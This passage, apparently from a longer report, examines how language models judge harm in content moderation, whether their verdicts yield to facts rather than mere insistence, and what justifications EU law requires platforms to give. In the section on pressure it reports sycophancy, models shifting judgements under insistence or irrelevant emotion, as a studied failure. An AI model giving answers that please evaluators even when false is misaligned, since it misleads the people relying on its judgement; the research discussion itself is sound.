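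Averaging each model's answers hid the problem by making four of the five models seem to have a neat ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of them, this ranking matched none of the individual sets of answers. So although averaging can cancel out mistakes, as it did with the 15 annotators, it can also create a moral outlook that appears in none of the original answers.

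The models had to answer without reasoning first, and might have been more consistent if they had reasoned. Wasson and colleagues also note that the order of options can reverse people's moral choices. A consistent ranking wouldn't prove competence either, because a model could consistently rank wrongs by how often people write about them.

### Changing for facts but not for pressure

Rewording tests show whether a verdict stays the same when it should. A competent judge must also change her verdict when she learns something that undermines it, but not just because someone keeps saying she is wrong. Suppose the woman posts only a screenshot of her ex's message, and a model marks it harmful. The table shows how several additions should affect the verdict.

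| Addition | What it contributes | The verdict should |
|---|---|---|
| "My ex sent me this. I'm asking what to do." | A defeater, because she is the target | Change, if the claim is credible |
| "This isn't harmful. You're wrong." | Insistence | Stay the same |
| "I posted it on Tuesday." | An irrelevant fact | Stay the same |
| "I've moderated posts for ten years, and this one is fine." | Weak evidence, if true | Probably stay the same |

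It is important to test how a model responds to both defeaters and mere insistence. Suppose an auditor tries 100 such posts. One model changes its verdict in 90 cases when given a defeater and in 85 when someone merely insists. Another changes its verdict in 10 cases and 5 cases respectively. The difference is 5 cases for both models, although the first changes its verdict under most challenges and the second rarely changes it at all. If a model changed its verdict in 90 cases for defeaters and only 5 for insistence, the difference of 85 would be good evidence that it responds to the facts.

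Libert and colleagues' fourth measure comes close to the defeater half of this test. In one job, a model has to answer a customer's question about a bank's use of data. The model is instructed to prefer sending a link to the privacy policy, but the customer wants a direct answer. In some versions, the researchers added that the bank's internal documents contained errors and only the link was correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes still quoted the documents, even when the customer preferred to read the policy online. It chose the right option in about 72% of the clarified versions of this job, against 50% for guessing. GPT-5.4 was right in all the clarified versions, although it was unreliable on the ambiguous ones.

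GPT-5.4 could have earned its perfect score by obeying, because the added information always came with permission or an instruction from someone in authority. The score therefore doesn't show that it recognises defeaters in general. A test that separates obedience from recognising defeaters would need versions in which a manager demands the wrong option without giving any new facts, and others in which the facts change but nobody in authority comments.

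There is reason to expect models to do badly under pressure, because developers often train them on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer answers they agree with. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* calls the result sycophancy, in which a model gives answers that appeal to its evaluators even when they are false. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. A judge should resist irrelevant emotion as well as insistence, although the two are different.

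Insistence can be hard to separate from evidence when it comes from the person affected. A woman who keeps saying that a message frightened her is repeating herself, but she is also the best witness to her own fear, and a model that had learned to ignore repetition might ignore her too. Claims of fact carry the opposite risk, that a model will accept a false one. A man who made a threat could write "My ex sent me this" above his own words, and a model given only the post can't check who wrote them. The reasonable response may be to state what the verdict depends on and pass the case to someone who can find out.

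### Who could recognise a better judgement?

Suppose a model keeps the woman's post up when all the annotators would remove it. An ordinary test would count this as a mistake, so the developer needs some other way to discover that the model was right.

Asking people which judgement they prefer is not enough to establish whether a system judges harm better than the people it learned from. In Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, people rated the answers of professional moral philosophers no higher than those of lay people. Philosophers may have no advantage in everyday dilemmas, or they may have one that the raters couldn't recognise, and the ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

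Style and prejudice also affect these preferences. In the experiments in *A moral Turing test*, people guessed whether a person or a language model had written justifications for moral choices, and were right less than 75% of the time. They were less likely to agree with a judgement if they believed it came from AI, whether or not it did, but in especially difficult moral cases they favoured the justifications that models had actually written. An earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, also found that people rated a model's answers as better in quality, most clearly for acts that directly harmed someone. These results show that models can write persuasively about harm. But popularity is a poor way to find judgements that are ahead of their time, because such judgements might well be unpopular.

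People can often recognise a better judgement once someone gives them the reason for it. An annotator who hadn't noticed that the woman was the target would probably accept the correction as soon as she reread the post. Many of a model's improvements could come from catching such oversights, because it can read thousands of posts without getting tired. To test this, the developer could show annotators the reasons for the model's verdicts where they disagree with it, and count how many change their minds. The developer should also show them reasons for verdicts the model did not reach, to check that they don't accept every argument they are given.

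This is much less helpful when people know all the facts but give them the wrong weight. Annotators who already know that a woman fears her ex, but think her fear is trivial, won't change their verdict when told that she is afraid.

### Adjusting principles and verdicts

Rawls's method, reflective equilibrium, offers a way to criticise even a unanimous verdict. We start with the judgements we are most confident about and look for principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, we revise whichever seems less credible on reflection, and continue until the two fit together. In 1951 Rawls described a procedure for drawing principles from people's judgements, and in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he allowed principles to correct judgements as well. Delphi's training covered only the 1951 procedure, as its developers recognised.

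Suppose the annotators who dismiss the woman's fear also marked 470 of 500 death threats from strangers as harmful, because such threats terrify people, but only 60 of 500 similar threats from ex-partners. No annotator would see this pattern while judging one post at a time, but a model could find it easily. The annotators would then have to explain the difference. If they said that ex-partners never act on their threats, someone could check whether that is true. If they could not explain it, their own principles would give them a reason to change their verdicts. By revealing the conflict, the model would have helped them judge better than they did when they labelled its training data, and they could see why the new verdicts were better.

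It isn't clear that a model could carry out the whole process alone. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a system in which several language models compare a first intuition with ethical principles, look for conflicts and adjust both. The system scored well for consistency and justifiability, but one of its own components did the scoring, so the result doesn't show that its advice was any better. *Limitations of Computational Morality* argues that attempts to compute ethics through reflective equilibrium are misguided unless they first clarify what the moral concepts mean. The method also needs fairly stable judgements to start from, and a model that ranks two wrongs differently when their order changes doesn't have them.

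Talat and colleagues' objection also applies here. If people arrive at their moral views partly through argument, a system that adjusted principles and verdicts by itself would give those who disagree no chance to reply. It might still reach the right verdict, but people would have little reason to accept that verdict until they had worked through the argument themselves.

Reflective equilibrium also doesn't guarantee that people reach the right view. When the annotators see the pattern in their labels, they could make their views consistent either by taking threats from ex-partners more seriously or by adopting the principle that what happens between former couples is a private matter. Each set of beliefs would be consistent, so a model that measured only consistency would rate them equally. The privacy principle would be harder to maintain if the annotators also had to account for the judgements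 of the women who received the threats.

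## What justification is owed to the people affected?

Suppose the platform listens to the women who received the threats, retrains its classifier and now makes very few mistakes. It removes a man's death threat and wrongly removes a woman's harmless post, and gives neither a reason. The verdict on the man's post is true, but he can't tell which rule he broke, and the woman can't show that the platform misread her.

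In *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, Zeynep Pamuk describes a policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025. An AI tool would search foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups, and the government would revoke the visas of the students the tool identified. The press reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government showed the students no evidence and did not explain how it used the tool. Some of the verdicts may have been correct under the policy, but neither the students nor the public could check.

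The person affected often knows facts that the decision-maker lacks, so telling her the reasons for a decision helps to correct mistakes. Having to give reasons also limits an institution's power, because without that requirement it can act on a grudge unnoticed. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) add, in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, that people see an automated decision as expressing the intentions of the institution behind it, and therefore want to know why the outcome is right as well as how the system produced it.

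A forum with 200 members probably owes them less justification than a government or a very large platform owes the people it affects, since the forum's members can easily go elsewhere. People who agree with Smart and colleagues that a morally justified decision must be open to challenge can still disagree about what the institution has to justify. It might have to defend each decision to the person who receives it, or the whole system to the public.

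### Justifying each decision to its recipient

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) take the first position in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*. They distinguish explaining a decision, which means telling the recipient how it came about, from justifying it, which means giving reasons meant to make it acceptable. If a bank tells a loan applicant that her income is below its threshold, it has explained the refusal, but she may still ask why the threshold is there. To justify the refusal, the bank could say that people below the threshold often can't afford the repayments, and offer to look at her case again if her income rises.

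A justification can appeal to technical accuracy, to a legal or moral norm, or to values that the recipient shares. It can also develop through a dialogue in which both sides give arguments. Tajouri and colleagues think that dialogue works best when the two sides' interests conflict, and illustrate this with university admissions in France. Since 2018, school-leavers have applied through the national platform Parcoursup. Rejected applicants make around 23,000 appeals a year to regional commissions, and a single university department may receive another 500 to 1,000 requests. Departments don't have the staff to answer them individually, so many applicants get standard replies.

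These replies often defend something the applicant hasn't questioned. The ministry can show that Parcoursup is legal and its matching algorithm is sound, but a rejected student with excellent marks wants to know why those marks weren't enough. Some replies also hide the real reason. One director of a master's programme in law says his field selects by grades even though the regulations forbid it. The platform records the rejected candidate's level as "satisfactory" and the level of those admitted as "excellent".

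This last case suggests a serious objection. If a justification succeeds when the recipient accepts it, an institution has a motive to give whichever reason sounds best. Tajouri and colleagues acknowledge this danger with the example of a company that rejects job applicants from outside a wealthy neighbourhood and says it wants to support the local economy, when its real aim may be to exclude poorer people. The standard can also be too strict, because a man who enjoys threatening his ex may never accept a reason for removing his posts.

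The best reply is that the reasons have to be ones a person could accept after fair deliberation, whether or not the person affected does. Tajouri and colleagues make this point when they write that a justification can succeed despite an unfavourable outcome. On this view, the man's refusal to agree doesn't matter. Persuading the job applicants isn't enough either, because they would probably have rejected the company's reason if they had known its real aim. But this reply makes the position more demanding, since someone now has to check whether the reasons are sincere, and a single applicant usually can't.

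Platforms filed about 21 million statements of reasons a day in the EU in the first part of 2026, far too many for a dialogue about each, but most people don't appeal. If one decision in 200 led to an appeal and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each appeal, the 105,000 daily appeals would take 17,500 hours, or 2,500 people reviewing for seven hours a day. Spread over all the platforms that file statements, this would be expensive but possible.

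### Justifying the system to the public

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, argue that institutions should justify the system and its design instead. An institution that uses an algorithm should publish the goal it serves, how the developers turned that goal into something measurable, and how well the algorithm achieves it. It should also prove that it applies the same algorithm to everyone.

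They give the example of a stadium that uses face recognition to keep terrorists out. The vendor would have to reveal, for instance, that it trained the system to maximise accuracy, which treats admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan. Security experts could then object that the first mistake is far worse. Similarly, the platform that removed the woman's post about her ex's threat would have to publish its guideline, the removal threshold of 0.8, the reasons for that threshold, and the classifier's error rate for quoted threats. She could then learn that the classifier gets 40% of posts like hers wrong, which she would not have learned from an explanation of her own case.

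Loi and colleagues make the stronger claim that if the design is justified and the institution applies it consistently, every resulting decision is justified, including those based on wrong predictions. They base this on John Rawls's view that people's shares of goods are just if they result from just institutions, whatever those shares are.

The woman might answer, "I understand that your system works well in general, but why can't you make an exception for me?" Loi and colleagues reply to this objection with a story about a hospital that allocates a scarce treatment by lottery. When the head physician's son needs it, the person in charge skips the lottery and gives it to him. This is unfair to the other patients, and if everyone could have the same exception, the lottery would no longer achieve its purpose.

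The reply works against people who want a favour, but the woman isn't asking for one, because she would want the platform to restore the post of anyone else who quoted a threat to get help. This exception would not defeat the purpose of a rule against threats. Rawls himself also distinguished between kinds of procedure. A fair lottery has no correct winner apart from whoever the draw selects. In a criminal trial, the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, so even a fair trial can convict an innocent person. Content moderation is usually more like a trial, since the woman either threatened someone or did not.

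Loi and colleagues could therefore defend the more modest claim that the platform did nothing wrong by removing the post when it had only the classifier's verdict to go on. Once she has shown that the verdict was mistaken, the platform needs a new justification for keeping the post down. An appeal doesn't violate consistency either, provided everyone can appeal on the same grounds.

Pamuk reaches a similar position by asking who gains power from an explanation. She criticises counterfactual explanations, which tell people what they would have had to change to get a different result. The platform could tell the woman that her post would have stayed up without the words "I am going to kill you". This might help her get the next post past the classifier, but it would also teach her to hide what her ex wrote, and it treats the problem as something she should fix. Detailed technical information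 isn't much better, because most people need experts to interpret it and come to depend on them.

According to Pamuk, the public needs an account of why officials set up the system, what they told it to optimise, and who gains and loses from it. In 2020 the UK government used an algorithm to predict the grades of school-leavers whose exams it had cancelled during the pandemic. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. If the government had given a counterfactual explanation, it would have told such students to work harder. Instead, it explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep to each school's past results, and people could see how these choices had favoured private schools. After protests, the head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned,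 although by Pamuk's account the algorithm had not broken any law.

Pamuk admits that this position depends on an engaged audience and on some way to punish officials, but the public may not care. Women who quote threats from their exes are a small share of a platform's users, and most of the others might be happy with a system that works well for them. If so, a justification that satisfied the public could still leave these women with nothing.

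Neither position therefore seems sufficient alone. The woman can't be expected to audit the platform's thresholds, and a public debate about thresholds won't restore her post. Kolářová and Schmude want institutions to give both kinds of justification, but they leave the main responsibility for checking a system with governing institutions. They compare leaving it to individuals with cookie notices, which made people responsible for protecting themselves and led many to click without reading. The person affected should only have to notice that a decision doesn't match what the institution claims to do, and should then have an easy way to trigger a review.

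### What European law requires

European law contains parts of both positions. The table shows which provisions concern how a decision was made and which concern why it is right.

| Provision | What the person can get | How was it made? | Why is it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A statement of reasons | Yes | Only under the law or the platform's rules |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | A reasoned decision on a complaint | Not specifically | Only under the law or the platform's rules |
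| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | A non-binding decision by an independent body | Not specifically | Only under the law or the platform's rules |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes | Not expressly |
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 15, after case C-203/22 | An explanation of how the company used personal data to reach the result | Yes | No |

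Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (Council of the EU text) requires a platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, to give the affected user a statement of reasons. The platform must state the facts it relied on, whether it used automation, and why the post breaks the rule it cites. The information must be specific enough for the user to appeal effectively, so a notice that mentions only "our rules on violence" would probably fall short.

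Article 20 gives people at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint shows that the post broke no rule. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them by automated means alone. The Act sets no minimum review time, so a reviewer who glances at the score and agrees with it might formally comply.

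Under Article 21, the person can also take the dispute to a certified independent body at little or no cost. If she wins, the platform pays the body's fees, but it doesn't have to follow the decision. She can still go to court. Small companies are generally exempt from Articles 20 and 21, but not from the duty to give reasons.

People who report illegal content also have these rights. If the woman's ex posted his threat publicly and the platform refused to remove it, she could challenge that refusal in the same way. A platform may therefore owe reasons for leaving a post up as well as for taking one down.

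Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision about them. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers only the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes uses in employment, education and migration, but not ordinary content moderation, so Article 86 would not help the woman.

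Article 86 doesn't yet help anyone else much either. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes the Act's general application date, 2 August 2026, as unchanged. But an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the rules for the systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A working document from the Council of the EU on the original proposal noted that Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, would not apply in the meantime. Article 86 therefore seems to be in force with no systems to apply to until December 2027.

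A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that data protection law entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation and challenge the decision, so a complicated formula would not be enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the company claimed that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh her interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

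The ruling requires an accurate account of how the decision came about, but it doesn't require the company to show that judging people by such data is fair. The court accepted the kind of counterfactual explanation that Pamuk criticises. It is also unclear whether the ruling covers the woman's post. The right applies to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and removing one post may not be significant enough.

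Tajouri and colleagues argue that European law requires explanations but not justifications. This is largely right about the two laws they examine, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation. The Digital Services Act goes further, since a platform has to say why a post breaks its rule, but the platform doesn't have to justify the rule itself. The Act comes closest to requiring this in Article 14, which requires platforms to consider users' fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression, when they apply their rules. Article 15 also requires platforms to report publicly the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools.

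### What the published figures can show

Platforms send their statements of reasons to the European Commission's public database, after removing any personal data. Researchers can use it to count the automatic removals and see which rules the platforms cited. But the database doesn't contain the posts, and the statement about the woman's post could be identical to one about a real threat. A researcher who finds 1,000 statements citing a rule on threats therefore can't tell how many of the writers had threatened anyone.

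Platforms must also publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. The share of reversals is not an error rate for all decisions. The Oversight Board, for example, has overturned Meta's original decision in most of the cases it has decided, but it chooses a small number of difficult and important cases from a very large number of appeals, so its record doesn't show that most of Meta's decisions are wrong.

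The same problem arises even when a reviewer considers every appeal. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and 900 of the removals are mistakes, an error rate of 9%. Meta's estimate of its precision on Facebook implies about the same rate. People who did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal, so suppose 200 of the 900 do, along with 200 of the other 9,100. The reviewers are right 90% of the time, so they restore 180 of the posts that were removed by mistake and 20 that broke the rules. They have overturned 200 of the 400 appealed decisions, or 50%, although only 9% of all removals were mistakes.

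Now suppose the notices are so vague that only 50 of the people with a good case appeal. The reviewers restore 45 of their posts and 20 others, which is 65 out of 250, or 26%. The platform has made as many mistakes as before and corrected far fewer of them, but the lower rate makes it look as if it has improved. If the reviewers confirmed every removal, the rate would be zero.

A decision can also be overturned when the classifier made no mistake, for example because the person added a fact that wasn't in the post or the reviewer read an unclear rule more generously. None of these figures includes threats that the classifier missed, because nobody removed them. To estimate the error rate, the platform would need people to carefully review a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody appealed. Appeals are still useful for finding out which kinds of mistake happen. For example,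 180 successful appeals about quoted threats would be a good reason to test the classifier on such posts.

### The woman's appeal

Suppose the invented platform is large enough for all these duties to apply. The classifier gives the woman's post a score of 0.84, and the platform removes it. In its notice, the platform tells her that an automated system found a death threat in her post, and that asking for advice neither condemns the threat nor raises awareness of it. The second point comes from the policy team's standard text, not from the classifier.

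She complains, "He sent this to me. I was asking my neighbours for help." A reviewer reads her post and sees that she is right about who was threatening whom. The reviewer decides that telling neighbours about a danger counts as raising awareness, restores the post and explains why. The table shows where the reasons in her case came from.

| Reason | Source | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The score of 0.84 was above the threshold of 0.8 | The model, and the staff who set the threshold | Explains the removal |
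| The rule forbids death threats, with two exceptions | The policy | Supports the removal if neither exception applies |
| The woman is the target and wants help | Her post and complaint, confirmed by the reviewer | Supports restoring the post |
| Telling neighbours about a danger raises awareness | The reviewer's reading of the policy | Brings her post under an exception |

The model's contribution explains what happened but gives her little basis for an argument. At most, learning that the words "kill you" raised her score would help her show that the classifier confuses victims with aggressors. The reviewer, by contrast, has made a new decision. He is giving his reasons for it, or at least the ones he is prepared to defend, rather than inventing a defence for the classifier's verdict.

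Another reviewer might read the exception narrowly and reject her complaint. She could then go to an independent body, which might agree with her, though the platform could ignore its decision. If the body instead found that the platform had applied its rule correctly, she would have received everything that Articles 17, 20 and 21 require, and her remaining complaint would be about the rule itself. Arguing with the reviewer would not change the rule. She would need the policy team to defend it publicly, with figures on how many people in her position it had silenced.

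Even the first reviewer's decision settles little beyond her own case. Unless the platform adds his reading to the guideline, the classifier will keep removing posts that quote threats, and the next woman who appeals may get the second reviewer. The decision may also come too late. An independent body normally has 90 days to decide, and up to 180 in very complex cases, but the woman wanted to know what to do about a message she had received the night before.
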